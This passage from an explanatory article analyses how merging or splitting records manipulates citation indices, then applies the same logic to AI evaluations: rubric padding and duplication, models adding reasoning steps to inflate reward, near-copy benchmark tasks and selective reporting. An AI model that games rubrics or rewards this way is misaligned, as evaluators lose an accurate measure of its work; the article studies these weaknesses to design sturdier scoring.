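2. The others in this group have exactly h citations, so each needs one more. Merge each of them with a different one of the author's least-cited articles.
3. Merge all the remaining articles into a single record. If it has more than h citations, the index rises to h + 1.

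If step 2 runs out of articles, or the last record has too few citations, no merges can raise the index. Using the least-cited articles in step 2 leaves as many citations as possible for step 3.

De Keijzer and Apt illustrate the notation with two short lists, which differ by a single citation. Both give an h-index of 3.

| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 5, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
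| Three most-cited articles | 5, 4, 3 | 5, 3, 3 |
| Merges in step 2 | 3 + 2 | 3 + 2 and 3 + 3 |
| Record from step 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 |
| Records with at least 4 citations | 6, 5, 5, 4 | 6, 5, 5 |
| Best possible h-index | 4 | 3 |

The lemma also supplies a condition missing from de Keijzer and Apt's opening example, in which an author with an h-index of 20 raises it by merging two articles with 11 citations each. The merged record has 22 citations, but an h-index of 21 requires 21 records with at least 21 citations each. The merge is therefore enough only if all 20 articles that already count toward the index have at least 21. If one of them has exactly 20, the author also has to merge that article with another. Under Google Scholar's unionCite rule, the merge also fails if two or more papers cite both articles, because each of those papers counts only once and the merged record has at most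 20 citations.

Repeating the fast method doesn't lead to the maximum h-index. If nine articles have one citation each, the method merges two of them in step 2 and the other seven in step 3, which gives two records and an index of 2. Merging those two records doesn't help, but three groups of three would have given an index of 3. The best grouping for one target index can be useless for the next, so finding the maximum involves the difficult problem of packing articles into groups.

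### Restricting merges to similar articles

A careful manipulator would avoid merging articles with completely different titles. Van Bevern and colleagues therefore add a compatibility graph, a network that connects two articles if merging them would look plausible. An author may merge a group of articles only if every pair in it is connected.

If each article resembles only a few others, the network splits into small, separate clusters. Under sumCite and unionCite, a merge in one cluster doesn't affect citation counts in another, so a program can handle each cluster separately. It checks which groups of articles are allowed and have at least h citations, then finds the division of the cluster that produces the most such groups. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the data multiplied by 3ᶜ, where c is the number of articles in the largest cluster. The value of 3ᶜ is 243 when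 the largest cluster has five articles and about 3.5 billion when it has twenty.

Small clusters don't make the problem easy under fusionCite, where merging two articles can remove a citation from another record. Raising the h-index by a single point is then NP-hard even if no article resembles more than one other.

Without restrictions on merges, even a gain of one point is NP-hard under unionCite. The proof uses the problem of finding a given number of people in a network who are all strangers to one another. Take a network of six people with eight acquaintances between them, and look for three mutual strangers. Van Bevern and colleagues' construction gives the author these articles:

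- Each person becomes an article, and each acquaintance becomes a paper by someone else that cites the articles of the two people involved.
- Four further articles have 8 citations each.
- Three further articles have 7 citations each, all from papers that cite nothing else in the profile.

The author's h-index is 7. To raise it to 8, the author has to merge a different person's article into each of the three articles with 7 citations, which brings the number of records with 8 citations to seven. The eighth record has to come from merging the articles of the three remaining people, and all eight acquaintance papers must cite it. If two of the people already used know each other, the paper for their acquaintance cites none of the remaining three, so the merged record has fewer than 8 citations. The author can therefore reach 8 only if the three people used in the first step are all strangers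 to each other.

De Keijzer and Apt's shortcut relies on simple addition, so it fails under unionCite, where the value of a merge depends on which papers cite both articles. This hardness result, like those for splitting under fusionCite, concerns the worst case. A real author can often find a useful merge by looking down the list of citation counts.

### What 35 researchers could gain by merging

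Van Bevern and colleagues tested merging on the 34 profiles they later used for splitting, plus one from the 2013 list that they later removed. They calculated how far each h-index could rise with a limited number of merges between any articles, and with unlimited merges between articles whose titles were similar enough.

When any merge was allowed, three were enough for every one of the 35 researchers to gain at least one point. Two merges could save half of each group at least this much work at the group's usual rate of growth:

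- about nine months for the 2011 list;
- about four months for the 2013 list;
- about 19 months for the IJCAI authors.

The figure for the 2013 list is probably too low because it assumes average growth of 2.77 points a year. At the corrected rate of 1.57 points a year, given in the 2020 article by van Bevern and colleagues, a one-point gain equals about eight months of average growth.

The gains mostly disappeared when the titles had to be similar. With a threshold of 0.6 or higher on the similarity measure from the splitting experiment, 75% of the researchers could gain nothing. The 2015 conference version reports the same share for the IJCAI authors at a threshold of 0.4. Large gains therefore required merging articles with very different titles, which a committee could discover by opening the merged records.

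At that threshold of 0.4, splitting could help 7 of the 22 IJCAI authors, so merges that look honest did not obviously help more than splits. However, the splitting experiment started from profiles in which a program had already merged similar articles, while the merging experiment started with all the articles separate. In the 2020 experiment, the program's merging often lowered the h-index, especially for the senior researchers on the 2011 list, so an author who tidies a profile as Google intends may well end up with a lower h-index.

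Van Bevern and colleagues recommend that hiring committees using the h-index either examine merges more closely or rely on databases that don't allow them. Merging articles with different titles can still be legitimate. *Manipulating Citation Indices in a Social Context* (Pavlou and Elkind, 2016) describes two groups that publish separate conference papers on related topics and then write a joint journal version. The researchers might reasonably want to merge all three, although the two conference papers look unrelated.

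### The g-index and the i10-index

Pavlou and Elkind extended the analysis to the i10-index (the number of records with at least 10 citations) and the g-index. The g-index is the largest number g such that a researcher's g most-cited records have at least g² citations in total. Unlike the h-index, it can rise when a paper that is already very highly cited gains more citations.

Under sumCite, maximising the g-index is trivial when any articles may be merged. An author whose profile has at least t articles and at least t² citations can reach a g-index of t by merging any of the articles until t records remain. The researcher with 100 articles cited once each could merge 91 of them, leaving ten records with 100 citations in total. The g-index would rise from 1 to 10, but the h-index would stay at 1 because only one record would have more than one citation.

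An author can raise an i10-index by merging articles that have between 1 and 9 citations until their total reaches 10. This never requires more than ten articles, so a program can check every group of up to that size. Under sumCite, even the maximum i10-index is easy to compute because the threshold is fixed. Pavlou and Elkind need to distinguish at most 1,500 kinds of group, based on the citation counts of the articles in them, however long the profile is.

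The table shows how hard the problems are when an author may merge any articles. "Easy" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and "open" means that the answer was unknown in 2016.

| Index | Counting rule | Gaining one point | Reaching a given target |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-index | sumCite | Easy | NP-complete |
| h-index | unionCite or fusionCite | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| g-index | sumCite | Easy | Easy |
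| g-index | unionCite or fusionCite | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| i10-index | sumCite | Easy | Easy |
| i10-index | unionCite | Easy | Open |
| i10-index | fusionCite | Open | Open |

Of the three indices, Pavlou and Elkind consider the h-index the hardest to manipulate, and count this in its favour. Its advantage over the g-index depends on sumCite. Under unionCite, which Google Scholar uses, raising either the g-index or the h-index by even one point is NP-complete, so the comparison there clearly favours the h-index only over the i10-index.

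A merge can also raise one index and lower another. In de Keijzer and Apt's example, merging the two articles with 11 citations each raises the h-index from 20 to 21 but lowers the i10-index by one, because two articles that each counted towards it become one.

### Merges that change someone else's index

Pavlou and Elkind also consider what happens if a merge carries over to the profiles of co-authors. Google Scholar did not work this way at the time, but they think the feature would be useful for honest researchers, since one author's tidying would benefit all the co-authors. The feature would also let authors influence one another's scores. A supervisor might postpone a legitimate merge to avoid lowering the index of a doctoral student about to look for a job. A researcher competing with a co-author for a post might merge their joint papers to lower the co-author's index.

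The g-index is especially vulnerable to this kind of sabotage because it can't exceed the number of records. Suppose a rival has 12 articles and a g-index of 10. Merging four joint articles into one leaves the rival with nine records and a g-index of at most 9. Under sumCite with unrestricted merges, a program can quickly determine whether an author can lower a rival's g-index without lowering their own. To lower a rival's i10-index, an author can merge two joint articles with at least 10 citations each, then make up for their own loss by merging some little-cited articles that the rival did not co-write.

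With the h-index, the problem gets harder when other people's scores matter too. Even under sumCite with unrestricted merges, it is NP-complete to decide whether an author can gain a point without harming a friend, or whether they can gain one without helping a rival. It is also NP-complete to decide whether an author can lower a rival's h-index without lowering their own.

### Why both splitting and merging can raise the same index

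Splitting and merging can both raise an h-index because the index leaves most citations unused. Splitting can use the surplus citations of papers that already count toward the index, while merging can combine the citations of papers that have too few to count.

If we draw a researcher's records as columns one unit wide, ordered from tallest to shortest, with each column's height showing its number of citations, the total area is the total number of citations. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) explains that the h-index is the side length of the largest square that fits into this shape from the bottom left corner. Citations above the square are more than their records need to count toward the h-index, and splitting those records can put the extra citations to use. Merging can do the same for citations to the right of the square, which belong to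 records with too few to count.

The square usually contains only a small share of the citations. Yong notes in *Critique of Hirsch's citation index* (2014) that h can't exceed the square root of the total number of citations. If every way of distributing a large number of citations among articles were equally likely, the typical h-index would be about 0.54 times that square root, leaving about 71% of the citations outside the square. Hirsch found that physicists usually have between 3 and 5 times h² citations, so 67% to 80% of the citations lie outside. In the data for mathematics and biostatistics in *Statistical Indicators of the Scientific Publications Importance* (2020), the ratio of citations to h² is above 5 in all but one case.

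Pavlou and Elkind illustrate both kinds of waste with a fictional researcher, Alice, who has an h-index of 5 and nine articles with 32, 25, 13, 8, 6, 3, 3, 2 and 1 citations. Her index requires only 25 of these 93 citations, five for each of her five most-cited articles. Another 59 are surplus citations on those five articles, and the remaining 9 belong to the four articles that don't count. If Alice merges the two articles with 3 citations each, the merged record has 6 citations and her index rises to 6, provided no paper cites both.

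Now suppose that the record with 32 citations is really a preprint with 18 and a journal version with 14, which Alice merged earlier, and that no paper cites more than one item in the profile. Splitting this record would also raise the index to 6, this time by using some of the surplus. Neither splitting nor merging alone can reach 7, but the two together can:

- Splitting the top record gives two records with 18 and 14 citations.
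- Merging the articles with 6 and 1 citations gives a record with 7.
- Merging the articles with 3, 3 and 2 citations gives a record with 8.

Alice then has seven records, with 25, 18, 14, 13, 8, 8 and 7 citations, and an h-index of 7.

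## Which scoring rules reward splitting

Splitting Alice's merged records raised her h-index from 5 to 7 without a new paper or citation. Many AI evaluations similarly divide a model's work into units, such as tasks, claims or steps, and use a scoring rule to combine the results for each unit into one number. That rule largely determines whether dividing the work differently would change the number.

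In rubric-based evaluation, a language model checks an answer against a list of criteria, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. If there are ten criteria with equal weights, each is worth a tenth of the score.

### Splitting, duplicating and padding

Splitting divides one unit into several without adding any achievement. For example, an evaluator could replace the criterion "recommends a policy and gives a reason" with one criterion for the recommendation and another for the reason. An answer that met the original criterion would then meet two.

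Duplicating adds a copy, near-copy or paraphrase of a unit already on the list. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers to a question about longer hours. One explains the benefits and drawbacks. The other is less informative, but its recommendation meets three overlapping criteria, so it scores higher when all criteria have equal weight.

Padding adds units that are trivial to get right. In another example from Yang and colleagues, one answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France, while another is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. A rubric with one criterion each for the fact, the heading and the closing would give the wrong answer 2/3 and the correct one 1/3.

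An evaluator can also have good reasons to divide a unit. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) break up any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers meet, because it does little to distinguish good answers from bad ones. They also remove overlapping criteria and give less weight to criteria with correlated results. The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

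They then tested how often the language model GPT-4o picked the better answer in 350 pairs. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, 70.0% with the refined criteria weighted equally, and 73.3% with the adjusted weights. Adjusting the weights led to about 12 more correct picks, a modest gain compared with that from the criteria.

### What each rule does

A **threshold count** is the number of units that reach a fixed value, such as 10 citations in the i10-index. Suppose the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole. If the whole reaches the threshold and r of its parts do too, splitting changes the count by r − 1, so the count rises when at least two parts reach the threshold. If the whole falls short, so does every part, and splitting doesn't change the count. Merging raises the count when units that each fall short reach the threshold together.

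**Sum.** If a 10-point task is split into two 5-point tasks, a model that solves both still gets 10 points. The total rises only if the same evidence is counted twice, as with the five papers that cited both versions in the first example of a split record. A rule that gives one point to every unit, whatever its size, is a count, and splitting one passed unit into five adds four points.

**Average.** Suppose a model passes k of n items, and the evaluator splits one passed item into m items that the model also passes. The score changes from k/n to

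(k + m − 1) / (n + m − 1).

If a model passes 6 of 10 items, splitting one passed item into five that all pass raises its pass rate from 60% to 10/14, or about 71%. In general, if the model passes k of n items, splitting one passed item into m passing items raises the pass rate by (m − 1)(n − k) / (n(n + m − 1)). For m > 1, this gain is zero only if the model already passes everything. To reach 90% from 6 out of 10, the evaluator would have to split one passed item into 31.

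Splitting a failed item into five failed ones lowers the score from 6/10 (60%) to 6/14 (43%). But if p of the m parts pass, the new score is (k + p) / (n + m − 1), which is higher than before when p/(m − 1) is greater than k/n. In the example, three passing parts out of five raise the score to 64%, while two lower it to 57%.

Duplicating and padding change an average the same way splitting a passed item does, because each extra pass adds one to both the numerator and the denominator. You therefore cannot tell from the average alone which of the three caused a gain.

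**Minimum and all-or-nothing.** If the score is the lowest score of any unit, adding copies of good units does not raise it. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to keep a model from increasing its reward by adding reasoning steps. An all-or-nothing rule, which requires every unit to pass, is the minimum rule applied to scores of zero and one.

Merging can still raise a minimum if a merged unit gets the average of its parts. Two units scoring 0.9 and 0.3 have a minimum of 0.3, but merged they score 0.6. Splitting also makes grading errors more harmful under these rules. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of correct units at random, a correct answer passes an all-or-nothing test 95% of the time if it is graded as one unit, but about 60% of the time if it is split into ten.

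An evaluator can keep the weight of each original item fixed when it is split. If ten items are each worth a tenth of the score and one is split into five parts, each part is worth a fiftieth. The split doesn't change the score if every part gets the same result as the whole. Otherwise the item gets partial credit, but it never counts for more than a tenth.

| Scoring rule | Splitting a passed unit | Duplicating a passed unit | Padding |
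|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Pays if at least two parts reach the threshold | Adds one | Adds one if the easy unit reaches the threshold |
| Sum | No effect unless shared evidence counts twice | Adds the copy's points | Adds the easy unit's points |
| Average | Pays if all parts pass and the score is below 100% | Pays if the score is below 100% | Pays if the score is below 100% |
| Minimum or all-or-nothing | Does not pay | No effect | No effect |
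| Fixed weight per original unit | No effect if all parts pass | No effect if the copy shares the original's weight | Pays if the easy unit gets its own weight |

Fixed weights require someone to decide which units belong together. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) groups criteria into broader dimensions of quality and gives each dimension equal weight, however many criteria it contains. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) makes similar benchmark tasks share weight. Both methods limit the effect of copies, but whoever defines the dimensions or the similarity measure can still influence the score.

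Another remedy is to weight criteria by importance. Yang and colleagues calculate the weights from a language model's pairwise comparisons of the criteria. This can prevent a heading from counting as much as a correct fact, but the formula does not by itself make copies of a criterion share one weight. If an essential criterion gets twice the weight of each of three copies of a lesser one, the essential criterion is worth 2/5 of the score and the copies together are worth 3/5. To correct this, the language model would have to rank the copies lower because they overlap.

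A hierarchy is another way to keep weights fixed. PaperBench, a test of whether AI systems can replicate AI research, divides the work into hierarchically graded subtasks, according to *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026). If subtasks share the weight of the task above them, splitting a task into more subtasks doesn't make it count for more.

### Only a proportional score resists every split and merge

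A short proof covers all scores that add up a value for each unit. Let x be the size of a unit, such as its number of citations, and suppose the sizes of the parts add up to the size of the whole. The score is the sum of g(x) over all units, where g is some function. Merging two units of sizes x and y changes the score by

g(x + y) − g(x) − g(y),

and splitting them again changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction.

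If this difference is never negative, g is superadditive, and merging raises the total score whenever the difference is above zero. If it is never positive, g is subadditive, and splitting raises the total score whenever the difference is below zero. With g(x) = x², four units of size 1 score a total of 4 separately and 16 when merged. With g(x) = √x, one unit of size 4 scores 2, while four units of size 1 score a total of 4.

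A score that resists every split and merge needs g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y) for all sizes. If no unit can have a negative score, this leaves only g(x) = cx for some constant c:

1. Merging n equal units gives g(nx) = n·g(x).
2. Let c = g(1). Step 1 then gives g(n) = cn, which settles the matter for whole numbers such as citation counts.
3. Since n units of size 1/n make one unit of size 1, g(1/n) = c/n. Therefore g(x) = cx for every fraction.
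4. Because no score is negative, g(x + y) is at least g(x), so g never falls as x grows. Any other size lies between fractions as close to it as we like, and its score lies between theirs. This again gives g(x) = cx.

Conversely, a proportional score stays the same under every split and merge, because cx + cy = c(x + y). Duplicating or padding still raises it, since each new unit adds its own cx.

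Splitting a unit also changes the number of units an ordinary average divides by, so the average isn't a sum of this kind. Weighting each result by the unit's size solves this. If every part gets the same result as the whole, a split then changes neither the weighted total nor the total size. Giving each original unit a fixed weight works for the same reason.

The h-index is based on threshold counts rather than a single sum. For each target h, let g(x) be 1 if a record's citation count x is at least h, and 0 otherwise. Adding g(x) over an author's records gives the number of records with at least h citations, and the author reaches the target if that number is at least h.

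For any target h above 1, this g is neither superadditive nor subadditive, so either merging or splitting can raise an h-index. Merging two records with h − 1 citations each creates a qualifying record where there was none, and splitting a record with 2h citations evenly turns one qualifying record into two.

A score that adds up a value for each record's citations can avoid rewarding both splitting and merging only if it is a multiple of total citations, one of the measures that Hirsch wanted to improve on. Under unionCite, even total citations can rise after a split. Counting each citing paper once for the entire profile would prevent this.

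### The closest theorem in economics

Economists found the same problem in bankruptcy, where a firm owes its creditors more than it is worth and a rule divides what is left. Creditors may merge their claims, or a bank may divide its claim among subsidiaries. De Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, shows how such changes can increase the creditors' payout under the Talmudic rule. When the firm is worth no more than half its debts, this rule gives each creditor half their claim, up to a limit that is the same for all creditors.

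Suppose 400 is available for claims of 100, 200, 300 and 400. The creditor claiming 400 receives 125, but would get 175 by splitting the claim into two of 200. If 700 is available, the same rule rewards merging, which raises the combined award for the claims of 100 and 200 from about 167 to 200. Under a proportional rule, claims totalling 400 out of 1,000 always receive 40% of the money, however they are split or merged.

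O'Neill proved in 1982 that the proportional rule is the only one that resists both splitting and merging and meets some further conditions, such as treating creditors symmetrically. De Frutos showed that it is the only one even without those conditions. De Frutos also proved that, within a broad class of rules, a rule resists splitting exactly when awards are convex in the claim, and merging exactly when they are concave. Roughly, an award is convex if each additional unit of claim adds at least as much as the one before, and concave if it adds no more.

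*Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) contains the theorem closest to the proof above. With at least three potential claimants, and with the total claims and the amount to divide held fixed, a rule resists merging and splitting exactly when each award is an additive function of the claimant's own claim. If the rule also distributes the whole amount and meets a mild condition that excludes erratic functions, it must be proportional. The proof above assumes that each unit contributes separately to the score, while Ju and colleagues allow each award to depend on everyone's claims and derive the separation.

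Resistance to equal splits alone is a strong requirement. Calleja et al. (2022) show in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems* that if claims are positive fractions or whole numbers, only the proportional rule resists merging and splitting by identical claimants. Steps 1 to 3 of the proof above also use only equal units.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) found a similar result in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, which compares ways to divide the reward that Bitcoin participants receive for contributing computing power. Bitcoin cannot stop people from opening several accounts. Suppose two participants contribute 4 units each, and one splits theirs equally across four accounts. That participant's share stays at 1/2 under a proportional rule. It falls to 1/5 if shares depend on the squares of the contributions, and rises to 2/3 if they depend on the square roots.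 Using squares also rewards merging, which using square roots discourages.

These theorems concern a fixed amount of money and claims of known size. An AI evaluation usually has neither. One model's score can rise without lowering another's, and a task or a statement in a text has no obvious size to use as its weight.

### Three questions for AI evaluations

Each of the following cases raises three questions, and the answers may differ from those for the h-index:

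- **Who draws the boundaries between units?** It may be the developer of the model, the evaluator, or the model itself when it decides how to divide an answer into steps.
- **Which rule adds up the units?** The same split can raise an average, leave a sum unchanged and lower a minimum.
- **Can the scored party respond?** A developer may choose what to submit, and training can shift a model towards whatever earns more reward. If neither can happen, a poor division of units may still make the score misleading, but nobody can exploit it.

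## Benchmark averages and near-copies of tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators give to many models, usually to compare their average scores. The first difference from the h-index is that a model cannot split one benchmark question into two the way an author can split a record. The people who build the benchmark control what gets counted, as do those who combine several benchmarks into one ranking and developers who choose which results to publish. Even builders with no stake in which model wins can favour one by accident if they test the same skill several times.

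### How one near-copy reverses a ranking

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three AI agents and three tasks. The test's builder then adds a fourth task, a minor variant of the third.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Near-copy of task 3 | Average of three | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 84 |
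| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 88 |

Agent A falls from first place to last and C rises from last to first, although no agent's abilities have changed. Over the first three tasks, A scores 6 points more than C in total. C scores 21 points more than A on the near-copy, so adding one near-copy is enough to reverse the order.

Real benchmarks contain similar repetition. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models call software tools, has 20 categories. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) compared the results of 109 models and found that the categories form only about seven groups. One group consists of simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, which mostly test the same skill.

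### Nash averaging

As a remedy, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed using the results to set each task's weight. They imagine a game in which one player chooses a mix of agents to maximize the average score, and the other chooses a mix of tasks to minimize it. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. An agent's Nash average is its average score, weighted by the equilibrium mix of tasks.

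For the three original tasks, the equilibrium gives task 1 a weight of 23/33, task 3 a weight of 10/33, and task 2 no weight. Agent A then scores (23 × 89 + 10 × 76)/33, or about 85.06. C scores exactly the same, and B scores 85. An exact copy of task 3 would take half of that task's weight and leave all three scores unchanged. The near-copy is slightly easier than task 3 for the equilibrium mix of agents, so it gets no weight and also leaves the scores unchanged.

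Balduzzi and colleagues prove that exact copies of tasks never affect the result, and the same holds for copies of agents. A builder could therefore include every available task without worrying about repetition. But the method has several costs:

- It often produces ties at the top. Every agent in the equilibrium mix must do equally well, so the method can't say which of them is best. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, the human player tied with the best programs. They took this as a sign that, in 2018, AI had not yet surpassed people on these games.
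- The weights depend on who takes part. If agent C withdraws from the example, the weight of task 2 rises from zero to about 0.29. One developer's entry can therefore change how much a task counts for everyone else.
- A tiny change in the results can shift the weights abruptly. In another three-agent example, the equilibrium jumps from an even mix of two agents to one agent alone.
- Users lose control. Someone who cares most about task 2 may find that it doesn't count at all.

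The guarantee also stops applying once a copy differs even slightly from the original, as Berriaud and Wattenhofer point out. A builder who adds a variant of an old task will rarely reproduce every agent's score exactly.

### Making similar tasks share their weight

Berriaud and Wattenhofer's clone-robust weights address near-copies. Their method places each task as a point in a space where similar tasks lie close together, then draws a ball of a chosen radius around each point. Each location inside at least one ball carries one unit of credit, which is split equally among the tasks whose balls contain it. A task's weight is its share of the total credit.

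If the four tasks from the example lie on a line, with task 1 at 0, task 2 at 10, task 3 at 20 and its near-copy at 20.2, then a radius of 1 makes each ball an interval of length 2. The intervals of tasks 1 and 2 don't overlap any others, so each task gets 2 units of votes. The intervals of task 3 and its near-copy overlap and together cover only 2.2 units, so each task gets 1.1. The total is 6.2 units, which gives tasks 1 and 2 about 32% of the weight each and the two similar tasks about 18% each. The weighted averages are 85.9 for A, 84.8 for B and 84.3 for C, so the original order is unchanged.

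Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that, with this method, every task keeps some weight, very similar tasks get similar weights, and small changes to the tasks change the weights only slightly. Adding a near-copy of a task also barely changes the weights of tasks that are very different from it.

The benchmark's designer still has to decide how to measure similarity. A maths question translated into French is a near-copy if the benchmark is about maths, but perhaps not if it is about languages. The designer also has to choose the radius within which tasks share weight. In the example, A stays ahead of C only if the radius is above about 0.31. With a radius of 0.1 or less, the intervals don't overlap, all four tasks count equally, and C wins again. A designer who wanted C to win could therefore choose a small radius.

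The original construction works only in ordinary geometric spaces, and its exact weights take so much computation that Berriaud and Wattenhofer estimate them by random sampling. In *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) describe a version that works with any measure of distance and is fast to compute exactly. It links every pair of items closer together than some threshold, gives equal weight to each group of items with the same links, and averages the results over many thresholds. Their main example is a news feed where someone posts thousands of variants of one message. They also leave the choice of distance open, but ask that it be transparent and agreed upon because it determines what counts as a duplicate.

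### How much current benchmarks overlap

Three audits from 2026 measured how far rankings depend on repeated or overlapping benchmarks.

Sha and Zhao analysed Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a ranking that the AI company Hugging Face based on six benchmarks. They used the scores of 4,576 models to calculate an "effective dimension". The calculation first breaks the differences between models down into six independent directions. If p₁ to p₆ are the shares of the total variation along these directions, the effective dimension is

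1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₆²).

The effective dimension equals 6 if all directions account for the same share of the variation, and 1 if a single direction accounts for all of it. On the leaderboard, the largest direction accounts for about 76% of the variation, and the effective dimension is 1.66. It ranged from 1.49 to 2.20 in seven subgroups of models.

The clearest overlap is between BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on 14 subjects. Their rank correlation is 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the models. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimension by less than 0.02, but the leading model dropped to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Sha and Zhao also tried 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks, and a different model came first in 38% of them. When they kept the weights closer to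 equal, this fell to 12%. Overlap can therefore leave the broad order of models intact and still affect which one comes first, the result people are most likely to quote.

Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, examined benchmarks for models that guide robots or reason about physical space. They collected the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks and ran 159 missing evaluations themselves. In two pairs of benchmarks, both members of the pair ranked the models very similarly, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.86. One pair tests whether a model can point to the right place in an image, and the other tests mainly whether it understands how objects are arranged.

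When Navasardyan and Davtyan replaced each pair with its average, 22 of the 51 models moved by at least three places. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell by eight, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is weaker at pointing than at other tasks, rose by nine. They don't claim the new ranking is the correct one, because merging the pairs is also a choice.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested how copies of a benchmark affect model rankings. Their data consist of 5,371 scores that developers published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. For each of eight benchmarks in turn, they added four exact copies to the data and ranked the models again. The table shows how many places a model moved on average under three ways of combining the scores.

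| Method | How it treats the benchmarks | Average movement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Puts scores on a common scale and averages them | 5.9 places |
| Equal-weight equating | Also adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty | 1.9 places |
| Density weighting | Also gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions | 0.6 places |

Density weighting does not need exact copies. When Lin and Lin paraphrased the copies' descriptions, models still moved only about one place on average. But the largest move by a single model was 44 places with exact copies and 55 with paraphrases.

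Density weighting failed in one realistic situation. When only a quarter of the models had scores on the copies, it moved models by 0.76 places, slightly more than the 0.68 under equal weighting. A benchmark and its four copies each get a fifth of the original weight, so a model with a score only on the original loses four fifths of the weight intended for that skill. Lin and Lin reduced the movement to 0.15 places by calculating each model's weights from only the benchmarks it has scores on.

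A fourth study found overlap across a wider range of tasks. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, each with two sets of software for using tools, on 54 benchmarks. They selected 12 of the benchmarks, and each of the others had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of those 12. This is much weaker evidence of duplication than the 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro, since a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variation in ranks unexplained. The result is also based on only 16 combinations of model and software.

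### Choosing which results to report

Developers can't split a benchmark's tasks, but they can choose which benchmarks to include in an announcement. Navasardyan and Davtyan write that companies report each new physical AI model on a hand-picked set of benchmarks, and that these sets barely overlap. Shi and colleagues find that papers and announcements about AI agents typically cover only a few popular benchmarks. In Lin and Lin's data, 90% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark have no published score, though some scores are missing because the benchmark didn't exist yet when the developer reported results.

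An average is easier to inflate by leaving results out than an h-index, which never rises when a little-cited paper is omitted. Omitting a below-average score always raises the average. Suppose a model is exactly as good as its rival overall, and its lead on each of 12 benchmarks varies randomly and independently around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A developer who publishes only the four best results will show an average lead of about 3 points, even though every published score is genuine.

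A developer can also report several tests of one skill that its model is good at. According to Navasardyan and Davtyan, the report on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 includes four pointing benchmarks. Pointing to objects and free spaces is useful for a robot, so this doesn't show that Google chose the benchmarks to make the model look better. But a reader who averages the published scores will count that skill four times.

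Weighting similar tasks less would help with the four pointing tests, but it can't restore results that a developer never published. Selective reporting needs a different remedy, such as having an independent evaluator run every model on the same tests.

### When overlap is worth keeping

A high correlation between two benchmarks doesn't prove that they test the same skill. Sha and Zhao acknowledge that the benchmarks may test different skills that current models happen to acquire together. The average correlation between MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects is 0.95, and the correlation between maths and physics is 0.99. A chemist choosing an assistant would still want chemistry questions included, because a future model could be good at physics and poor at chemistry. If the builders had removed chemistry as redundant, the benchmark wouldn't show that weakness.

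Correlations also depend on which models the researchers include. The correlation between scores on MATH (competition problems) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) is about 0.5 across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but −0.64 in a selection of 188 better-known models. A builder who looked only at the second group would conclude that the two benchmarks complement each other unusually well.

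General ability explains part of the overlap. Navasardyan and Davtyan used nine benchmarks unrelated to physical space to estimate each model's general ability, then removed its effect from the scores on the 12 physical AI benchmarks. The average correlation between those 12 fell from 0.49 to 0.25. For one pair it fell from 0.73 to 0.20, so those two benchmarks probably test different skills that stronger models tend to have. The two pairs that the audit had merged still had correlations of about 0.8, which makes them much better candidates for sharing weight.

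A benchmark can also include many similar tasks because that kind of work is important. If half of a programmer's work is fixing bugs, a benchmark for programming assistants might reasonably devote half its tasks to bugs, even if models' results on them are highly correlated. Giving those tasks less weight would make the benchmark less representative of the job. The benchmark's builder could state the weights so that users can tell deliberate emphasis from accidental repetition.

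Discarding benchmarks also loses information. Lin and Lin tested how well rankings based on ten selected benchmarks and rankings based on their full collection predicted results on benchmarks they had held back. Using the full collection raised the average rank correlation from 0.80 to 0.84 for models with at least three scores among the ten, and from 0.77 to 0.80 for a broader group. The gain was smaller and no longer statistically significant after they removed 38 benchmarks on which developers had used inconsistent test conditions.

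Reducing the weight of similar benchmarks made no clear difference to these predictions. The reason to do it is therefore to protect a ranking from copies. There is little evidence so far that it makes the ranking more accurate when nobody has added copies.

### Why related questions make error bars too small

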